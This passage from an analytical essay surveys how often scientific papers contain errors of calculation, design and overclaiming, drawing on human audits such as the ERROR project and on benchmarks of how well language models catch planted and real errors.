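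*Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) reports similar results for GPT-4 Turbo on 60 reference abstracts from the same experiment. Given a definition of spin and a list of its types, the model caught all the spun abstracts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the others. It then flagged 44.6 per cent of 663 abstracts from leading psychiatry journals. If its false alarm rate was the same there, about 39 per cent of those abstracts contained spin.

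These models are old, and current ones may well be more accurate. But the test was probably too easy, because Boutron and colleagues had removed the spin from half the abstracts, making the contrast sharper than it would be between two ordinary papers. All 30 trials were also about cancer and had non-significant primary outcomes. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the people who labelled the abstracts. Koechli and colleagues point out that spin has no ground truth, so when a model disagrees with a label, the model's answer could be the more defensible one.

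Readers can confirm some of a model's objections by looking at the paper, such as that the conclusion leaves out the primary outcome. They can't confirm others, such as that "encouraging" is too strong, because the authors can reasonably disagree.

### Is overclaiming a flaw in the research?

One could object that spin affects only a paper's wording, not the research itself. The breast cancer trial's data would be the same whether its conclusion read "at least as effective" or "not more effective", and a careful reader could ignore the conclusion and look at the numbers.

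But many readers rely on the conclusion. Yun and colleagues cite research finding that clinicians are 2.4 times more likely to look at the abstract than at the whole paper. In the 2014 experiment, clinicians and cancer researchers rated treatments 0.71 points more beneficial on a 0–10 scale when the abstract contained spin. They also rated the spun trials as less rigorous, so they weren't completely taken in. All 22 language models were more susceptible to spin than the experts, including the models that were good at detecting it when asked. The models' plain-language summaries also kept the spin, so they could mislead patients who never see the abstract.

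An overclaim also counts as a consequential flaw if correcting it changes a main conclusion, as it did in the breast cancer abstract. An optimistic phrase in the results section may not count if the authors later say plainly that the treatment didn't work.

The objection is right that an overstated conclusion is easier to fix than an invalid measure. Authors can correct the conclusion by rewriting a sentence, but they may have to run the study again if they used the wrong questionnaire.

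## What do audits that record every kind of error find?

To find out whether wrong p-values are more common than bad designs or inflated conclusions, someone has to read each paper for every kind of error and record all of them. Few people have done this. AI researchers have built larger collections of errors to test their models, but they left out some kinds on purpose.

### Paying reviewers to find mistakes

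The ERROR project (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) pays experts to look for mistakes in highly cited papers. Reviewers earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that grows with the seriousness of the errors they find, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*. The authors must agree to take part, and The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that they receive a small fee. They supply their data and code, so a reviewer can rerun the analysis as well as question the design.

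Four of the project's decisions show the range of what reviewers find:

| Paper | Decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cikara and others (2014) | Minor | Rounding, effect sizes, a misprint in the degrees of freedom |
| Joel and others (2017), on romantic attraction | Minor | Copying slips, undocumented handling of missing values, an optimistic way of testing a model |
| Lades and others (2020), on mood during the pandemic | Moderate | Missing corrections for multiple tests, understated uncertainty, duplicate participant numbers |
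| Hehman and others (2018), on police killings | Major | An outcome that did not properly adjust for population |

Only the last of these affected a core conclusion. Hehman and his co-authors reported that police killed Black people disproportionately often in regions where White residents showed more implicit racial prejudice. ERROR found that their outcome measure, a difference between two proportions, did not adequately adjust for how many Black people lived in each region.

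Suppose, for example, that Black people make up 5 per cent of residents and 10 per cent of those killed by police in one region, and 30 per cent of residents and 60 per cent of those killed in another. Their share of the deaths is twice their share of the population in both regions, but subtracting the population share from the death share gives a gap of 5 percentage points in the first and 30 in the second. Anything more common in regions with a large Black population could then seem linked to police killings.

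A model that adjusted better for population found no significant link with racial prejudice, but a second link, with a stereotype that associates Black people with weapons, remained. Rerunning the original script would not have revealed the flaw, because the script ran the intended calculation. The reviewer had to see why that was the wrong calculation. With the data, anyone can now run both models, but choosing between them still takes some knowledge of statistics.

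Most of the errors in the other three papers were easier to confirm. A program can find duplicate participant numbers, and rerunning the analysis will show that a model used 40 predictors, not the 38 reported. The text of the pandemic study stated that the results had been corrected for multiple testing, but only those in the supplement had been. ERROR reports that 11 of the 42 significant results in the article lost significance after correction, but the main conclusions held.

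The attraction study shows that the same flaw can matter in one paper but not in another. The study used machine learning to predict romantic desire between people who had not yet met. The reviewer thought one set of accuracy figures was probably too high because of how the researchers had reused their data to test the models. But the researchers had also tested the models on an independent sample, and their conclusions were safe because they relied on those more cautious results. *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* says readers might have drawn different conclusions if the paper had reported only the first set.

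One consequential flaw in four papers is far too little evidence to estimate a share. The papers are also unusual because their authors had kept their files and let a stranger search them for mistakes. Careless researchers may be less willing to agree to that.

### Classifying errors, and planting them

Brown, Kaiser and Allison (2018) proposed a classification of errors across a whole study: bad data (from poor measures, designs or samples), mistakes in managing data, mistakes in statistical analysis, errors of logic and errors of communication. Someone with the study's files can catch most mistakes in managing data, but recognising bad data, faulty logic and overstated conclusions usually takes judgement.

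Statistical analysis is the hardest category to classify. In 2014, Allison read a paper that estimated how a change in fast-food consumption would affect children's weight, and noticed that its mathematical model overestimated the effect. Its authors retracted it. The error was in the choice of model, as in the study of police killings, so a computer could have checked every step of the arithmetic and found nothing wrong.

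A classification of errors doesn't show how often each type occurs or how often readers notice it. Researchers can measure how often readers notice errors by planting some in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) did this with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They sent each reviewer three papers, one after another, and planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each paper.

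In the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29 per cent. Training made little difference, and the averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers caught biased randomisation most often, and more than 60 per cent of those who rejected the papers identified it. Knowledgeable people can therefore miss about 70 per cent of the major flaws in a manuscript, even when they are visible in the text. Any audit that relies on one reader per paper probably undercounts the flaws that need judgement, whereas fatigue doesn't affect a program that recomputes p-values.

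### Ninety-one errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* presents SPOT, a collection of real errors of several kinds from ten scientific fields. On a first look, mechanical checks seem able to catch nearly all of them.

| Type of error | Number | Could a mechanical check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equation or proof | 37 | Yes, if someone can put the argument into a form that a computer can test |
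| Duplicated figure | 27 | Yes, though a person has to rule out innocent explanations |
| Inconsistent data | 18 | Yes, by comparing the text, tables and figures |
| Statistical reporting | 4 | Wrong values, yes; unsuitable tests, no |
| Identity of a reagent | 3 | Sometimes, by comparing the label with a catalogue |
| Set-up of an experiment | 2 | Seldom |

The first three types make up 82 of the 91 errors, or 90 per cent. Without the equations and proofs, which can be hard to translate for a computer, the total falls to 45, or 49 per cent. The 32 errors that led to retraction were concentrated among the equations and proofs, so the share of the most serious errors that mechanical checks can catch depends even more on whether a computer can check a proof.

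The way Son and colleagues built the collection explains much of the 90 per cent. They started with authors' comments on withdrawn papers and readers' comments on the website PubPeer. They used a language model to keep only comments that pointed to a particular place in a paper, which left 1,855 withdrawn papers and 25,378 PubPeer cases. They then removed papers from before 2024 and errors that a reader could find only with other papers, data or code, which left 58 withdrawn papers and 215 PubPeer cases. They give one total for both removals, so we can't tell how many errors they removed because the paper alone didn't reveal them.

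Next, they kept only errors that the original authors had acknowledged, which favours errors that are hard to dispute. This step and the removal of errors that can't be seen in the paper both raise the checkable share.

Thinning out the duplicated figures lowered the share of errors that a program can find to 90 per cent. With 100 duplicated figures instead of 27, the first three types would make up 155 of 164 errors, or 95 per cent. Neither percentage is an estimate for science as a whole, because even the original mixture of errors probably reflected what PubPeer's users look for.

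*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* used the same withdrawn papers to build a larger set, which has a similar slant. After discarding vague comments, the researchers read the remaining 2,190 and excluded any problem that a reader was unlikely to find in the manuscript, such as a bug in the code, unreliable raw data, an error in a paper the work relied on, or a problem that only new observations had revealed. They also dropped cases that gave exactly the same reason, such as a "crucial sign error in equation 1", because arXiv seemed to have offered that wording as a template in its early years.

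Of the 1,225 remaining papers, 51 per cent are in mathematics, 27 per cent in physics and 19 per cent in computer science. Statistics, biology, economics and a few other subjects account for only 46 papers. The set includes hardly any papers from medicine and psychology, where researchers often worry about confounding and invalid measures. Good results on this set would therefore show that a critic can find mistakes in derivations, but would reveal little about how it would handle a study of office workers.

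### Mistakes in published AI papers

Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 AI papers that were chosen at random, not selected for known mistakes. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Experts reviewed a sample of the flags and confirmed 83.2 per cent of that sample.

| Where the mistake was | Share of flagged mistakes | Share of planted mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and formulas | 54.0% | 66.7% |
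| Text | 31.4% | 55.9% |
| Tables and figures | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Cross-references | 5.3% | 53.8% |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker caught 60 per cent of them. If it catches the same share of natural mistakes, the 4.66 flags per paper include about 3.9 real mistakes, and each paper contains about 6.5 in total. That estimate is shaky, because the experts confirmed flags only in papers with a suspected serious mistake, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

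The experts and the checker often differed on which mistakes were substantive. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the experts classified 86 as substantive and the checker classified 76, but only 62 of these were the same. They therefore differed on 38 of the 100 mistakes that either classified as substantive.

The checker ignored design choices, so the table leaves out flaws such as a comparison in which a new method gets far more tuning than its rivals. The high share of mathematical mistakes therefore does not show whether they are a bigger problem in AI papers than unfair experiments.

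The average number of flagged mistakes per paper at the NeurIPS conference rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain this, because the average also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. The checker could propose a correct fix for about three-quarters of the mistakes, so authors could have removed many of them before publication.

### Mathematics as a special case

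Mechanical checks can probably catch the largest share of serious flaws in mathematics, because the evidence for a conclusion is the proof printed in the paper, which doesn't depend on a sample that could be biased or a questionnaire that could be invalid. If someone rewrites the proof in a formal language, a computer can check each step.

One mistake that Bianchi and colleagues describe is in the proof of a theorem about networks of connected points. The proof assumed that if two networks give the same final summary, they must have the same end points. The checker objected that equal summaries show only that the end points have the same collection of values, not that they are the same points. Anyone trying to formalise the proof would get stuck at that step, even if they had not noticed the gap. This would not show that the theorem is false, since a different proof might work.

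A large test of this approach came in October 2026, when the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days. According to Axiom Math's "Formalizing the Enormous Theorem", the check exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. So computers may be able to check for nearly every error in a proof, even though few of those errors are consequential. But mathematicians had relied on this proof for decades, so a fatal mistake was less likely to have survived in it than in an obscure new paper.

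A computer can confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. If whoever translated the theorem defined a term too narrowly, the computer may accept a proof of an easier result.

Language models that read ordinary proofs are less reliable than formal checking. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests AI verifiers on mathematics papers containing errors that the authors later corrected. Even with eight attempts at each paper, the verifiers missed roughly 40 per cent of the known errors, and they reported several others per paper that matched none of the known ones. Newer models have probably improved on this, but the result illustrates how a reader, human or AI, can miss errors that a formal check could catch.

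Typical errors differ by field. In SPOT, the errors in mathematics, physics and computer science are mostly in equations, while those in biology are mostly duplicated figures. A program can look for both kinds, but biology papers also depend on how the lab work was done. Papers in the social sciences and much of medicine often have no proof or photograph to check, and their conclusions depend on the sample, the measure and the comparison. A single figure for the share of errors that programs can catch across all of science would therefore depend on how many papers came from each field.

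### How much AI systems now catch

AI systems have improved so quickly that results from 2025 are mainly of historical interest. This table gives the best result in each of several tests:

| Test | Errors | Best system | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, May 2025 | 91 that authors admitted | o3 | 21% |
| *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, mid-2025 | Errors in 245 withdrawn papers | o3 | 51% |
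| Litvak, June 2026 | 100 planted in psychology papers | GPT-5.5 | 71% |

The tests differ too much for the last column to show a trend. For example, o3 did far better on the withdrawn papers than on SPOT, partly because half of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics. In SPOT, given four attempts, it found 63 per cent of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, generally a weaker model, found 44 per cent of the duplicated figures. A model's overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors in the test.

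*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested models only on consequential flaws. Language models rewrote passages in machine-learning papers so that a key claim no longer held, which produced 713 flawed papers. The best model, GPT-5, listed the planted error among its top three candidates 19 per cent of the time and among its top ten 39 per cent. GPT-5 had itself planted 265 of the errors. Because the planted errors could be of any type, the results don't separate wrong calculations from bad designs.

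The clearest evidence of progress comes from economics. Olaf Willner and David Yanagizawa-Drott had used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating policies, far too many to check by hand, and wanted to know whether AI could check them. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), they drew up a codebook of errors that such papers can contain and tested how well 80 combinations of models and settings caught them. The first reasoning models caught around 30 per cent of the errors. By February 2026, about 18 months after those models were released, the best models caught five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99 per cent.

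That figure applies to papers with one known error each. Models caught a smaller share when a paper contained several errors, as a bad paper probably would. Their confidence also did not reliably show when a person should take a second look.

An audit's findings also depend on its codebook. As an example of what a verifier should test, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a paper that reports downloading census data, using a particular kind of regression and finding an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Someone with the files could check each of those claims. It is much harder to tell whether the regions that adopted the policy were already changing for some other reason. A score of 99 per cent on errors with a known answer doesn't show how often a model would raise such a doubt, or how often the doubt would be right.

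### Are design flaws harder for AI than calculation errors?

The few tests that cover both arithmetic and design errors show a more complicated pattern than AI critics simply being better at catching the arithmetic ones.

Litvak's planted errors belong to 62 categories, including statistics, causal inference and measurement validity. The models caught nearly every error in his first set, so he made it harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, he removed a transformation that the meta-analysis required, and in another he deleted the sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main outcome.

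Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing tool, was among the best systems at finding problems of method and design, statistical errors and internal contradictions. It was among the weakest at finding faulty causal inference, missing information and results that might not generalise. It caught 57 errors in all at about 50 dollars a paper, while GPT-5.5 caught 71 at 30 cents a paper.

*ProReviewer* reports a similar mixture of failures for a small model trained to review papers. Given 115 papers with one planted error each, the model mentioned the error in 27 per cent of its reviews. The rival systems did worse, including one built on a model about 50 times as large, which mentioned the error in 21 per cent. Most of the failures involved overlooked inconsistencies between numbers or mistaken reasoning about which variable caused which. A fixed procedure could have caught only the inconsistencies.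 In other cases, the model identified the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review.

These results fit Zubeldia and colleagues' finding that Claude Code caught more than twice as many numerical errors after receiving detailed instructions. A language model that doesn't do the calculations can miss a wrong total as easily as a confounder. Developers can fix the problem with totals by adding a calculator, but there is no equivalent tool for confounders.

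Planted design flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because they can contradict the rest of the paper. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes errors made by changing one statement and leaving the rest of the paper alone. In one example, the original paper says that the model is trained and tested on separate data. The altered version says that the same data is used for both, but its section on the set-up still describes separate sets.

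Testing on the training data is a serious design flaw, but a reader can find this planted example without knowing that, because two passages contradict each other. In a real paper with the same flaw, the authors might not mention the overlap, or might describe it consistently and see nothing wrong with it. The same study plants overclaims by changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods", which the results table contradicts. Real authors more often use a phrase like "encouraging results", which can't be checked against a table.

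*Not Search, But Scan* (2026) defines errors of design more strictly, as flaws that would prevent researchers from identifying the effect "even with infinite data and perfect measurement". The flaw in the earlier example of the useless drug fits this definition. The study separates such errors from errors of sampling, measurement and arithmetic. However, it includes only errors that a professional reviewer could clearly identify from the PDF alone, which rules out many of the most troublesome ones, such as the confounding in the walking study.

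### When nearly every paper gets flagged

A model can also catch a high share of errors by objecting to everything. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three freely downloadable models the full text of articles from eight journals. He asked the models whether each article contained any "clear errors" in the design or application of its methods, and told them not to mention anything they were unsure about.

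Gemma 3 reported clear errors in 97 to 100 per cent of the articles, depending on the journal. GPT-OSS reported them in 58 to 95 per cent, and DeepSeek R1 in 58 to 86 per cent of the articles for which it gave a usable answer. The results depended more on the model than on the journal. In the journal *Humanities*, for example, Gemma 3 flagged 97 per cent of the articles and GPT-OSS 58 per cent.

Thelwall checked the models' claims about 30 articles by hand. Some were wrong, and others correctly identified trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point or "increasing" instead of "decreasing". Two plausibly identified a real problem, but both were too complex for him to be sure. The models were not the strongest available, and the check was informal. Still, if 20 per cent of papers had a consequential flaw, a model that flagged every paper would find all of them but be wrong about the other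 80 per cent.

Planted errors can't measure this problem, because nobody knows how many other mistakes the papers already contained. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors in Litvak's ten papers and made 512 comments in total. With its reasoning turned off, it caught 66 and made 704 comments. Litvak did not have experts judge the hundreds of other comments, so they may have been nonsense or excellent criticism.

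Treating every unlisted criticism as false goes too far in the other direction. Son and colleagues did this and gave o3 a precision of 6 per cent, so about one in 16 of its objections matched a listed error. They thought it highly unlikely that models had found real errors missing from the list. But Bianchi and colleagues' figures imply four confirmed mistakes per paper, and if papers in other fields have a similar number, some of o3's unlisted objections were probably right. When language models judged o3's criticisms of withdrawn papers, they accepted 30 per cent on average.

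### Working back to the true mix of errors

Litvak suggests estimating how common each type of error is by running the best reviewing systems on ordinary papers, counting the errors of each type, and adjusting for the share of each type that the systems usually miss.

Suppose the systems find 50 calculation errors and 10 design flaws in a set of papers. Calculation errors make up 83 per cent of the errors found. But if tests with planted errors show that the systems catch half of the calculation errors and a tenth of the design flaws, the papers probably contain about 100 of each, so calculation errors probably make up only about 50 per cent of the total.

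The method fails for any type of flaw that the systems never catch, because multiplying a count of zero still gives zero. Litvak points out that this makes the method unusable for now. Experts would also have to remove the false alarms first. If six of the ten design flaws were false alarms, the corrected total would be 40 instead of 100. If planted design flaws are easier to find than natural ones, the adjustment will be too small.

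A more direct approach is to have people check everything in a few papers. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports an audit of papers written by AI, some by a team of AI agents that check each other's work and some by a single agent. For each paper, human raters went through the numbers, the claims, the sentences that cite other work and the references. These are the totals for four of the papers:

| What the raters checked | Items | Errors |
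|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 559 | 1 |
| Claims | 150 | 5 |
| Sentences citing other work | 53 | 0 |
| References | 51 | 0 |

Five of the six errors were therefore in claims, usually because the paper stated a result for a wider class of methods or settings than it had tested. The team of agents generated about ninety times as much text along the way as the single agent, but both averaged 1.5 errors per paper, so more checking by AI had not removed the overclaims.

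This pattern is what one would expect if AI agents copy numbers from their own output more accurately than people do, though four papers on two topics are a tiny sample, and an overbroad claim is not always a paper's main claim. As more papers come from such systems, mechanical checks may find fewer errors in them without the papers' conclusions becoming more reliable. The raters' sheets also had no row for experimental design, so an unfair comparison reported with the right numbers could have passed the audit.
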